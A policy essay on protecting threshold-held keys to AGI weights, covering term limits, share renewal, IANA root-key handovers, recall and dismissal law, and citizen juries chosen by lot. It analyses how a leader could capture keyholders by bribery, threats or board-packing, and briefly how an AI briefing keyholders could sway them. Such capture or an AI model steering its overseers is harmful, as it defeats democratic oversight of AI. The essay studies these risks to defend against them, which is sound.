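Term limits give officials less reason to behave well once they cannot return to office. Brazil provides unusually good evidence of this, because its mayors may serve only two terms in a row and federal auditors have checked how they spend public money. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, compared mayors in their first and second terms between 2001 and 2004. First-term mayors, who could stand again, misappropriated a 27 per cent smaller share of federal funds, a difference of about $55,000 for an average municipality. The difference remained when they compared places where the previous mayor had narrowly won or lost re-election, so it probably doesn't just reflect differences between towns.

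This is a weaker argument for letting keyholders serve again than it first appears, because voters decide whether a mayor gets another term, whereas a president might decide for a keyholder. A keyholder who hoped for a second term would then have a reason to please the president, which the keys are meant to prevent. Appointed keyholders should therefore serve a single term, though reappointment makes more sense if an independent body grants it.

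The Brazilian study also suggests that scrutiny can substitute for the prospect of re-election. Ferraz and Finan found little difference in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors where a municipality had local media or a public prosecutor. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* estimates that audits cut later corruption by R$567,135 a year per municipality. Votes recorded by name and an inspector who can refer cases to prosecutors could give a keyholder in a final term similar reasons to behave, as long as the courts stay independent.

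Term limits can also move power to people who do not rotate. In the 1990s, many American states limited how long their legislators could serve. Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found that the limits strengthened governors and state agencies and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. The evidence on lobbyists is less clear. New legislators rely on lobbyists more for information, but lobbyists have to build new relationships every few years. Ferraz and Finan describe the research on state legislatures as "more mixed" than that on governors.

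U4 describes an economic model by Bayar with a similar result. When officials rotate, each client may find it too expensive to cultivate every newcomer, but a middleman who remains in place can do it once and sell the connection to many clients. Rotation therefore increases corruption in some conditions. Bayar proposes rotating officials so often that the middleman can't keep up.

A keyholder on a single term will be looking for another job. An AI company could offer one without putting anything in writing, and a president could offer an ambassadorship. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the agency had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. An AGI keyholder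 could impress a future employer by asking hard questions, but a leader who wants a yes vote has no reason to reward a keyholder for asking them.

A simple remedy is to pay former keyholders well to stay out of AI companies and political appointments. At $2 million a year for ten years, with one keyholder leaving each year, this would eventually cost $20 million a year. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the expense would hardly matter. The harder problem is that some of the best candidates would refuse the post because they want to go back to working on AI.

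### Old shares in retired hands

Unlike a voter, a keyholder who leaves office can still use their power if they keep a copy of their cryptographic share. Suppose seven keyholders each hold a share, any five shares can unlock the weights, and each year one of the seven retires and passes their share to a successor. If every retiree secretly keeps a copy, after five years the five retirees can unlock the weights without help from anyone in office. Three retired keyholders and two serving ones could also do it.

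Cryptographers can prevent this by changing all the shares without changing the secret. In the 2-of-3 example of Shamir's scheme earlier, the secret was 7, the line was y = 7 + 3x, and the shares were 10, 2 and 5, with numbers wrapping around after 10. Suppose the third keyholder has just given the third share to a successor. The renewal then works like this:

1. Each serving keyholder secretly picks a random line that passes through zero. Say the three slopes are 5, 9 and 1.
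2. Each of them works out the height of that line at x = 1, 2 and 3, and privately sends each colleague the height at that colleague's position.
3. Everyone adds the three heights for their own position to their old share. The result is their new share.
4. Everyone destroys their old share and the numbers they exchanged.

| Position | Old share | Sum of the three heights | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
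| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line y = 7 + 7x, which still crosses the y-axis at 7. Any two of them recover the secret. For example, the first two give 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which wraps around to 7. But combining the first keyholder's old share with the second's new one gives 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 instead of 7. For a higher threshold k, the keyholders use random curves of the form b₁x + … + bₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ instead of lines. Real schemes also check that every curve passes through zero, because a dishonest keyholder could otherwise corrupt the secret.

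If the project renews the shares at every handover, five retired keyholders will have shares from five different curves, which are useless together. But old shares from the same curve can still be combined, so in a 5-of-7 scheme at least three of the seven keyholders must destroy their old shares after each renewal. Nobody can prove that they didn't photograph a share before destroying it, so it is safer to keep each share inside a chip that never displays it.

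The project could also re-encrypt the weights under a new secret and delete the old encrypted file. The old shares are then useless unless someone has already copied that file. Anyone with a copy and enough old shares can still decrypt it, however often the project changes its keys afterwards.

### How the internet hands over its root key

Computers find websites through a shared directory, and digital signatures let them check that its entries are genuine. These signatures form a chain that begins with a single root key. IANA, the organisation that manages the top level of the directory, involves outsiders in guarding this key so that people don't have to trust its staff alone.

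Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven outside officers must take part before anyone can use the device that holds the root key. Each of the two secure sites has its own seven officers. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them can restore the root key from a backup after a disaster. Each volunteer must prove once a year that they still have their share.

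Each officer holds a metal key to a safe deposit box inside the secure site, rather than a share. The box contains a card that helps activate the device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes how an officer hands over to a successor. The departing officer opens the box together with a staff member who has a second key, and the newcomer checks what is inside. Staff then change the lock, so that copies of the old key no longer work, or give the newcomer an empty box and schedule the old lock for replacement. The newcomer receives two new keys, tests both and signs the log.

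The recovery shares have weaker protection. Under the 2022 procedure, the departing holder gives the successor the same share in a sealed bag, after staff check the bag's serial number. To issue new shares, IANA would have to gather all seven holders and load a new recovery key into every device. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that four of the seven recovery posts have changed hands since 2010. A thief who had copied each of those four shares before it changed hands would be one share short of the threshold, if IANA had never issued new ones. The thief would also need the encrypted backup, which stays at the secure sites.

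IANA's limits on service are loose. Its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* sets no precise term for officers but allows IANA to retire them after five years. The document sets no limit for recovery holders. Three of the seven recovery holders and one of the 14 officers have served since 2010.

IANA replaces at most one officer because of long service at each regular ceremony, so that experience passes to the newcomers. Resignations can still coincide, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) describes a session that replaced two of the seven officers at the Californian site. Eleven of the 14 officers have taken up their posts since 2022, including all seven at the eastern site.

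IANA also chooses all the volunteers who check it, from people who apply, though they may not work for the organisations that run the root zone. If an AGI project chose its own keyholders this way, its leader could replace the whole board without breaking any rule. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) also allows staff to drill open the boxes on camera in an emergency if the officers cannot attend. That is sensible for a service the whole internet needs, but an AGI project's leader could invent an emergency to bypass the keyholders.

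Physical handovers can also be slow. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA expects an emergency ceremony to take place 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. That would be fast enough to restart a paused AGI but not to stop a running one. Replacing the root key has taken far longer. According to a timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, preparations began in 2020 for a change in 2021. The pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, and IANA then abandoned one new key because its hardware was becoming obsolete. The change was eventually scheduled for October 2026.

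The ceremonies show that outsiders can reliably help guard a key for many years. They are much weaker evidence about capture, because the officers follow a published script and have little to offer someone who wants to bribe them. An AGI keyholder, by contrast, would decide whether a president could use the most powerful technology in the world.

### Whether any term is short enough

Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself. If the decisive choices fall within six months, a board with one vacancy a year has only an even chance of replacing a member in that time, so the keyholders in office at the start will make nearly all the decisions.

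Shorter terms do not solve this. If the seven keyholders served staggered six-month terms, a seat would open every 26 days. A leader who filled the vacancies would have four appointees in about 15 weeks. Short terms make it harder to build a corrupt relationship with a keyholder, but easier to fill the board with loyalists.

The first appointments matter more than the length of the terms. To set up a staggered board, someone must appoint all seven keyholders at once and give them first terms of different lengths. If the president chooses all seven, staggering offers no protection until years later, when the important decisions may already have been made. Several bodies should share the first appointments, even if they don't share the later ones. The law could also bar keyholders from voting on irreversible decisions during their first six months, which would stop a leader from swaying such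 a vote by appointing new keyholders just before it.

Term limits would be more useful in a long slowdown such as Plan A. Over ten years, seven-year terms would replace every keyholder at least once, and bribers would have time to build the relationships that rotation disrupts. Single seven-year terms with divided appointments seem reasonable in that case.

However, experts are scarce, and a project loses one whenever a keyholder leaves. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. A project would need to find one qualified keyholder a year with seven-year terms, but seven a year with one-year terms. Simultaneous departures disrupt even well-run organisations. IETF Administration LLC (2024), which manages the business side of the internet's main standards body, had to draw up a formal transition plan because term limits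 would remove its chair and treasurer in the same month.

New keyholders could sit with the board for six months before they vote, but they would still depend on the project's permanent staff and, increasingly, its AIs to explain the work. An AI that briefs every new keyholder is like Bayar's middleman, because it stays while the officials change. Whoever trained the AI could influence every keyholder it briefs. Keyholders should have advisers from outside the project and AI systems that the project's leader does not control.

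## Recalling a keyholder

With seven-year terms, a keyholder who takes a bribe in the second year could keep voting for five more unless someone can recall them. But a leader could also use recall to remove an honest keyholder they find inconvenient. Whether recall is a good safeguard therefore depends largely on who can start one and who chooses the successor.

No AGI plan includes a recall procedure, so the evidence comes from elected officials in California, Taiwan and Peru, American regulators, South Korean impeachments and the board of one AI company.

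### Six choices in a recall law

| Step | Possible rules | What a captor would want |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a recall | Petition by voters; request by legislators, an inspector general or other keyholders | To start one alone |
| Grounds | None, or specific misconduct | Any excuse |
| Support needed | Signatures to begin; a simple or larger majority to remove | A bare majority of allies |
| The key meanwhile | The keyholder keeps it or loses it | Opponents lose theirs at once |
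| Interim holder | Nobody, a deputy or a temporary appointee | A temporary appointee who is loyal |
| Successor | Election, deputy or new appointment | To choose the successor |

The grounds for recalling AGI keyholders matter because part of their job is to refuse powerful people. California's constitution forbids courts to review the reasons for a recall. In Washington State, a judge decides whether the charges, if true, would justify one. Washington's rule is safer for AGI, since a leader could otherwise use any excuse to punish a keyholder for voting no. Published votes might help to prove that a keyholder took a bribe, but how a keyholder votes should not be a ground for removal.

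The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned a Federal Reserve governor, offers a useful test of whether the alleged misconduct makes the official unfit for the post or the president merely wants someone "more congenial" in it. If a president could remove governors for any past misstep, governors would have that in mind whenever they voted. A leader with powerful AI could search a keyholder's whole life for such missteps.

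If keyholders can be recalled only for misconduct, one who sincerely admires the president and always votes accordingly can't be removed, because they have broken no rule. This kind of recall therefore does nothing about a board that a leader filled with loyalists from the start.

Staff may be the first to notice misconduct, but they would risk their careers by reporting it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving staff who raise safety concerns a surrogate to represent them, so that they can remain anonymous. The same arrangement could work for complaints about keyholders.

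### When voters decide

In June 2020, opponents of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, got permission to collect signatures for a recall. They needed about 1.5 million, and a judge gave them four extra months because of the pandemic. Californians voted on 14 September 2021 and kept Newsom by 62 per cent to 38. The election cost about $200 million. Newsom had all the powers of the office throughout the recall process.

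For an AGI project, the 15 months would matter much more than the money. If METR's trend held, AI systems at the end of that period would complete tasks 18 times as long as when the petition began.

California's method of filling the seat is also risky. The same ballot asked who should replace Newsom if the recall passed, and the candidate with the most votes would have won, even without a majority. Larry Elder led with 3.6 million votes, while 7.9 million people voted to keep Newsom. If the recall had narrowly passed, Elder could have taken office with far less support than Newsom had.

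Taiwan's 2025 recalls were an attempt to change control of the legislature. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), held 52 seats and the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held 51, but the KMT and a smaller party together had a majority. According to WYSU (2025), the DPP needed voters to remove at least six KMT members and then to win the by-elections.

Campaigners spent months gathering signatures and forced votes on 31 KMT legislators. To remove one, "yes" votes had to outnumber "no" votes and come from at least a quarter of eligible voters. All 24 legislators on the ballot in July survived. According to an early count in the Taipei Times (2025), "yes" votes had reached the required quarter in only six of the 24 contests, and "no" votes were ahead in all six. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's Great Recall Movement Is Officially Over* (2025) reports that the other seven survived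 in August by about two to one.

Party loyalty probably explains much of this. The Diplomat (2025) notes that the July votes took place in districts that traditionally favour the KMT, where campaigners failed to win over its supporters. The KMT called the recalls retaliation for the DPP's loss of its majority, but KMT groups had also tried to recall 15 DPP legislators. The Wikipedia article *2025 Taiwanese recall votes* says those groups collected too few signatures, and it puts the cost of each vote at NT$16–20 million. At that price, the 31 votes cost roughly US$17–21 million in total.

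Peru has used recall far more than either. Between 1997 and 2013, more than 5,000 local officials faced recall votes, and about a third of them lost their posts. The political scientist Yanina Welp found that defeated candidates often drove these campaigns. They had good reason to, because removing more than a third of a council triggered new elections, in which they could stand. Peru abolished these replacement elections in 2015 and let substitutes from the original election take over. Recall votes then became much rarer, but the same reform limited when they could take place, so it's hard to say which change mattered more.

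An AGI recall law could follow Peru's later rule by giving a recalled keyholder's seat to the deputy appointed with them. Voters could still petition for a recall, but the petition should trigger an independent inquiry rather than an election. An inquiry can examine classified evidence and take less than 15 months.

### When officials decide

| Who removes | Case | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
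| Voters | California's governor, 2020–21 | 15 months from the start of the petition | Stayed in office |
| Legislature, then a court | South Korea's president, 2024–25 | 111 days, suspended throughout | Removed |
| President, at will | Two US trade commissioners, 2025 | Immediate | Removed; the Supreme Court approved 15 months later |
| President, for cause | A Federal Reserve governor, 2025– | More than 15 months so far | Still in office |
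| Fellow directors | OpenAI's chief executive, 2023 | Immediate | Back within five days |

A legislature has democratic authority but may protect its own party's keyholders. In the United States, Congress can remove an executive official only by impeachment, which requires a majority vote in the House and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Between 1789 and 2025, the Senate convicted only eight officials, all of them judges.

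South Korea's impeachment process, which involves both the legislature and a court, is the closest real case to a quick suspension followed by a slower removal. President Yoon lost his powers on the day the National Assembly impeached him, 111 days before the Constitutional Court removed him.

The same procedure also suspended officials whom the court later reinstated. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, who was standing in for Yoon, lost his powers for 87 days. The Assembly impeached Lee Jin-sook two days after she became head of the broadcasting regulator, and she was suspended for 174 days. During that time, the regulator's five-member commission had only one active member and could not make decisions.

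Fellow keyholders can act faster than a legislature and know more about what happens in the meetings, but they may be the ones who are colluding. On a board of seven with a threshold of five, five corrupt members can approve anything without the other two, but they might expel those two to keep the deal secret. A court that had no part in the appointments is the safest body to decide on permanent removal, provided it must rule by a deadline.

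### Dismissal at will

A leader who can dismiss keyholders at will has little need to bribe them. Dismissing one might be enough to make the others understand the threat.

For ninety years, American law let Congress create regulatory commissions whose members the president could remove only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't allege misconduct. The commission had been evenly split between the parties, and the dismissals left it with only Republicans.

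In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three on 29 June. The majority held that the commission exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will too.

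The Court did not consider an AGI board, but this ruling would probably apply to the one that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The Court's reasoning covers executive power in general, and deciding how the government may use a powerful weapon is a core executive power. The board's supporters could argue that it differs from the trade commission because it would control a government project rather than regulate private companies, but that looks like a weak reason to exempt it.

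On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that governors of the Federal Reserve do have protection. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook in August 2025 over another administration official's accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Fortune (2025) calculated that replacing Cook would give Trump's appointees a 4–3 majority on the board. The Court held that Cook should have had notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It based the exception on a tradition of independent central banks that goes back to the eighteenth century, and no AGI board could claim such a tradition.

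A right to a hearing protects an official much less if the accuser organises the hearing. On 5 August 2026 the White House gave Fed governor Lisa Cook 21 days to answer the charges against her, according to Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook*. In October it set up a committee to investigate. PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased". Cook declined to appear at its December hearing, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The courts have not yet decided whether the accusation is true or would justify dismissal.

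Court orders have allowed Cook to keep voting during the dispute, but the Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while her case continued. If an AGI board made its main decisions in those 15 months, the temporary order would matter more than the final judgment.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of an agency's members to be present, or a supermajority for every decision. It warns that such rules might prevent the agency from acting quickly or at all. That risk is reasonable to accept when the agency is approving irreversible AGI decisions.

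Suppose the president has four loyal keyholders on a board of seven and dismisses the other three. If approval still takes five votes, the president must get the Senate to confirm a fifth loyalist. Confirmation may take only weeks. The Senate confirmed Stephen Miran to the Federal Reserve by 48 votes to 47 on 15 September 2025, 39 days after Trump announced his nomination. The five-vote rule would protect the keys for longer if the opposition controlled the Senate and the law barred temporary appointees.

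Forethought's international project is less vulnerable to a leader dismissing keyholders, since no leader could dismiss another country's keyholder. But each head of government may be able to dismiss their own country's keyholder, in which case the nine leaders would effectively control the nine keys.

### How OpenAI's staff and investors reversed a removal

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed the other two, including Sam Altman, whom they also dismissed as chief executive. The board had the legal power to do this because it belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

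By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors lost their seats.

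The directors had the formal power of removal, but the staff could stop the company from operating and Microsoft could offer them jobs. An AGI board might face the same problem if it dismissed a keyholder whom the project's leader wanted to keep. If the government had banned frontier training elsewhere, staff would have fewer other places to work, but they could still refuse to work.

Many OpenAI employees may have thought the board was wrong to remove Altman, so their support for him is not clear evidence that staff will protect a captor. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. Staff could also refuse to work after a president dismissed an honest keyholder, although that threat would weaken as AIs took over their jobs.

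The secrecy of the dismissal also hurt the board. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later explained that they had told almost nobody because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. This meant they could not persuade staff or investors beforehand. The board could have suspended Altman just as quickly, then held an inquiry that heard both sides. That might still have failed, but staff would have been asked to accept a final decision only after the evidence had been heard.

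### Quick suspension, slow removal

A recall law for AGI could separate suspension from permanent removal. An inspector general, or any three of seven keyholders, could suspend a keyholder within hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it. To remove the keyholder permanently, the accuser would have to give written reasons, disclose the evidence to the keyholder and prove the case at a hearing before that court within, say, 90 days.

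During the suspension, nobody else should use the key, and it should count as a refusal. The number of votes needed for approval must also stay the same. This table shows what happens to a board of seven with a threshold of five:

| Members suspended | Members left | Refusals needed to block if the threshold stays at five | Votes needed if the threshold becomes two-thirds of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
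| 0 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Approval is impossible | 3 |

Suppose a leader controls four of the seven keyholders and gets two of the three opponents suspended. If the threshold stays at five votes, all five remaining keyholders must agree, so the last opponent can still block any decision. If the threshold falls to two-thirds of those left, the leader's four votes are enough. Letting the leader appoint temporary replacements would be just as bad, because two loyal stand-ins would raise the leader's total to six.

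If the number of approvals required stays fixed and nobody stands in for a suspended keyholder, a leader gains nothing by suspending an opponent, who would have refused anyway, while suspending a bribed keyholder removes an approval. Mistaken suspensions therefore tend to delay decisions rather than let dangerous ones through.

Suspensions can still cause harmful delays. Three at once would prevent all approvals, as happened at South Korea's broadcasting regulator. Allowing any three keyholders to order a suspension adds little to this danger, because three can already block an approval by refusing. But an inspector general who could suspend three keyholders would gain a veto. The law could limit the inspector to one suspension at a time and forbid a second suspension based on the same evidence.

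A suspended keyholder should also keep any power to order an emergency stop, unless the complaint is that they misused it. Otherwise, a leader could silence the keyholder most likely to raise the alarm.

Cryptographic keys make it more complicated to remove a keyholder permanently. The remaining keyholders must renew their shares, as they would after any departure, and in a 5-of-7 scheme five shareholders must cooperate to create a share for the successor. Three captured keyholders could therefore obstruct their own replacement, because only four others would be left to cooperate. A court could hold a sealed share for each deputy in advance, but a thief who broke into the court might then get enough shares to unlock the weights.

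### After an irreversible decision

Recall is most useful after a vote but before it takes effect. If the law required a 30-day wait before releasing an AGI's weights, the approval could lapse whenever suspensions left fewer than five valid votes. A release that passed 5–2 would stop if an inspector found during the wait that one of the five had taken a bribe. After a 7–0 vote, stopping the release would take three suspensions, so a briber could protect the result by buying more votes than necessary.

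Removing keyholders after a release can stop them from approving the next system, which may be much more capable, but it won't bring the weights back. An inquiry may also reveal who paid the keyholders and whether other approvals were corrupt.

The threat of recall might deter some keyholders before they vote, but losing a post is a small penalty for someone who has just received $100 million. Prison would deter more people, but neither threat would do much to deter a keyholder who expects that the decision will end democratic government or give control to AIs that nobody can overrule.

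## Choosing citizen keyholders by lot

A leader who appoints the keyholders can pick loyal ones, and so has little need to bribe or dismiss them. Term limits and recall make it slower to fill the board with loyalists, but somebody still chooses each successor. Sortition chooses keyholders by lottery, so a leader can't pack the board as long as the draw is fair. But the leader can still bribe or threaten keyholders after the draw, and ordinary citizens would need a lot of help to understand what they were voting on.

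None of the AGI plans described earlier gives citizens a key, so most of the evidence comes from trial juries, citizens' assemblies and two old republics.

### Four ways to use a lottery

| Design | Example | Time in office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few citizens with long-term keys | Three citizens sit among the keyholders | Years | A captor has years to bribe or threaten them |
| A fresh jury for each decision | Nine of twelve new citizens must approve a release | Days or weeks | Jurors depend on whoever briefs them |
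| A standing body with one collective key | A majority of 100 citizens counts as one keyholder | One or two years | Members and their staff become political insiders |
| An oversight jury | Twelve citizens judge whether officials were captured | Days or weeks | Officials have already made the decision |

Giving a few citizens long-term keys is the weakest design. The citizens would gain experience, but anyone trying to bribe or threaten them would have years to learn about their debts and where their children go to school. Unlike a head of government, they would have no security service to protect them.

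Shamir's method makes a collective key fairly easy to build. The body's share of the secret is itself a number, so its 100 members can divide it again so that any 51 can restore it. The restored share then counts as one key of nine, and it could still be restored if 49 members lost their pieces. A fresh jury can't hold shares before it is drawn, so a court might have to hold the jury's share and use it only after the jury approves, which works only if the court respects the verdict.

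Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* makes the best case for oversight juries. A jury would sit for a few weeks at most, and service would be compulsory. It would rule only on whether the opponents of an official decision had proved that officials favoured a private interest or faction over a defined public interest. Advocates would argue both sides, as in a trial. Depending on the law, the jury could overturn the decision or only send it for further review.

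Bagg gives three reasons why a lottery resists capture. Nobody can influence who gets the post. Jurors have no political career, so nobody can tempt them with a promotion or a later job in the industry. And they don't share the habits and blind spots of the political class. Bagg would still leave policy to elected and appointed officials, because lawmaking is so open-ended that jurors would need years of training, and whoever trained them could manipulate them.

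Bagg had regulators, company mergers and defence contracts in mind, not AGI. An AGI project could use the same kind of jury to ask whether keyholders had approved a training run for corrupt reasons. But if the jury can only send a case for review, it won't stop a release that takes effect the next morning.

### What AI proposals would let citizens decide

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans chosen by lot. A constitution here is a document setting out the values that a company trains its AI to follow. After a three-month briefing, the members would serve for two years and choose three constitutions. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures.

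A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. It could refuse and give up the contracts, so the Council would bind only the government, as a customer. The Council would have no say over whether anyone trained or released a model, and it might have no power over a state-run AGI project, which would not need to win a federal contract.

The Council would also depend heavily on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The centre would probably help to prepare the briefings, and it would assess the candidates and could recall the Council to consider amendments. Frazier says the centre would not choose the constitutions, but a president who controlled it could influence the people who did.

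In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes citizens' assemblies to oversee AGI. Separate juries would consider safety, the economic transition, rights and justice, and global issues. Another jury would settle conflicts between these juries, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief. Vergne wants the assemblies to be "sovereign" over AI but gives them no specific legal power, such as a veto over a training run. A briber could use the ledger to check how each juror voted, unless it recorded only the result.

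Other proposals are global. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests that AI models consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a set of principles within months, which online discussions and then national and global assemblies would revise. Landemore compares the force of these principles to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that rival companies and governments would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. That requires verification and a witness all sides believe, and they propose a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

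According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), a coalition of British campaigners that marched in London in February wants citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions the government must implement. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for the British government to set up a permanent assembly that would make recommendations instead.

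Lazar and Pascal (2023) write in *AGI and Democracy* that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Whoever invites the input still chooses the questions and can ignore the answers, so an assembly that can only advise a board would not deter one that had been captured.

### The arithmetic of a random jury

If a share p of the population would back a would-be captor, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of n people contains at least k supporters is

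P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For two of three citizens and 20 per cent support, this gives 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

| Panel | Votes the captor needs | 20% support | 40% support | 60% support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One citizen | 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Three citizens | 2 | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| Twelve citizens | 9 | 0.006% | 1.5% | 23% |

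A captor with 20 per cent support controls a single citizen drawn by lot one time in five, but controls a jury of twelve only about once in 16,000 draws. This is the strongest argument for drawing twelve people instead of one or three.

A lottery protects the public from a small group of insiders much better than it protects a minority from a popular leader. A random jury resembles the public, so it is more likely to side with a leader who has more public support. If 60 per cent of people would let a president use an AGI to stay in power, nearly a quarter of juries would have enough supporters to approve it.

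With a threshold of nine, any four jurors can also block an approval. If 20 per cent of people would reject the release of an AGI whatever the evidence, about one jury in five would include at least four of them. If half of people would, 93 per cent of juries would include at least four.

The same calculation shows a danger in oversight juries. If nine of twelve jurors must vote to overturn a decision, a captor needs only four friendly jurors to protect it. A captor with 20 per cent support would get those four about one time in five. If nine jurors must instead approve the decision before it takes effect, the captor's chance falls to 1 in 16,000. Bagg suggests that a jury reviewing defence contracts might require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which would make a corrupt decision even harder to overturn.

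### What changes once a captor knows the names

These figures assume that the jurors decide independently and that nobody has approached them. If a captor learns the twelve names and can bribe or frighten half of those who were not already supporters, each juror goes along with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The chance of winning at least nine of them then rises from 0.006 per cent to 23 per cent.

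A captor may find it easier to persuade the jurors together than one by one. If a single misleading briefing has a 10 per cent chance of convincing the whole jury, the captor's chance of success is at least 10 per cent, about 1,600 times the original figure. Adding jurors doesn't reduce this risk, because they all hear the same briefing.

A captor could also spend far more on each juror than any campaign spends on a voter. Candidates and their backers spent roughly $16 billion on the American federal elections of 2024. Divided among twelve jurors, the same sum would be more than $1.3 billion each. It could pay for bribes, private investigators, and AI systems that studied each juror and wrote messages tailored to them.

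Bagg accepts that people could bribe or threaten jurors but thinks the police can deal with cash and violence more easily than with hints about a future job. That is reasonable for a dispute over a merger but less reassuring for an AGI, because the person trying to corrupt the jurors may be the president who appoints the head of the police, and control of an AGI might be worth any bribe a juror demanded.

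A court could help protect the jurors by keeping their names secret and housing them together until they had voted. They could vote by secret ballot, because open votes would expose them to the pivotal bribes described earlier. Investigators could also make fake bribe offers, so that jurors could not be sure an offer was real.

### From invitation to jury

Drawing a citizens' assembly takes more than pulling names from a hat, because most people decline to take part. The usual method has four steps:

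1. The organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people. For a Swiss assembly on AI in 2025, the Federal Statistical Office gave the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university, 7,000 addresses in French-speaking Switzerland.
2. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers. University graduates, for instance, tend to volunteer more than other people.
3. The volunteers state their age, education and so on, and the organisers set quotas to correct the imbalance. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
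4. An algorithm draws a panel that meets every quota.

Older algorithms added people one at a time and were designed only to meet the quotas. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that this left some volunteers with almost no chance of being chosen. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance was 6.4 per cent, but at least one volunteer had a chance of no more than 0.03 per cent.

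Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, starts with a few panels that meet the quotas. It sets each panel's probability of being drawn so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has the best possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. It then looks for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates. Once no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random using those probabilities. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance of selection to 2.6 per cent.

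Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. Suppose 90 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and the panel has five places for graduates and five for everyone else. If the draw treats people with the same education equally, each graduate has a 5.6 per cent chance of a place and each non-graduate has a 50 per cent chance. If one graduate claims not to have a degree, their chance rises to 45 per cent. If ten of the graduates worked for a captor, they could expect about half a place between them by telling the truth and two and a half by lying.

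LEXIMIN can make the problem worse. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that volunteers can sometimes guarantee themselves a place by claiming the characteristics the algorithm most needs. Their alternative, called Goldilocks, chooses the lottery with the lowest value of

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

The first part of this score penalises lotteries that make anyone too likely to be chosen, and the second part penalises lotteries that nearly exclude someone. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks did nearly as well as LEXIMIN at protecting the volunteers with the lowest chances, and nearly as well as the best known method at limiting manipulation. It could not help in the graduates example, where the quotas fix everyone's chances. An AGI project should check volunteers' answers against official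 records.

Baharav and Flanigan also describe how to make the draw public. The organisers publish an anonymous list of about 1,000 panels and pick one live, so that anyone can count how often a given volunteer appears. This makes it hard to rig the final draw. But someone trying to capture the panel who could match the entries to real people would learn whom to approach before the draw.

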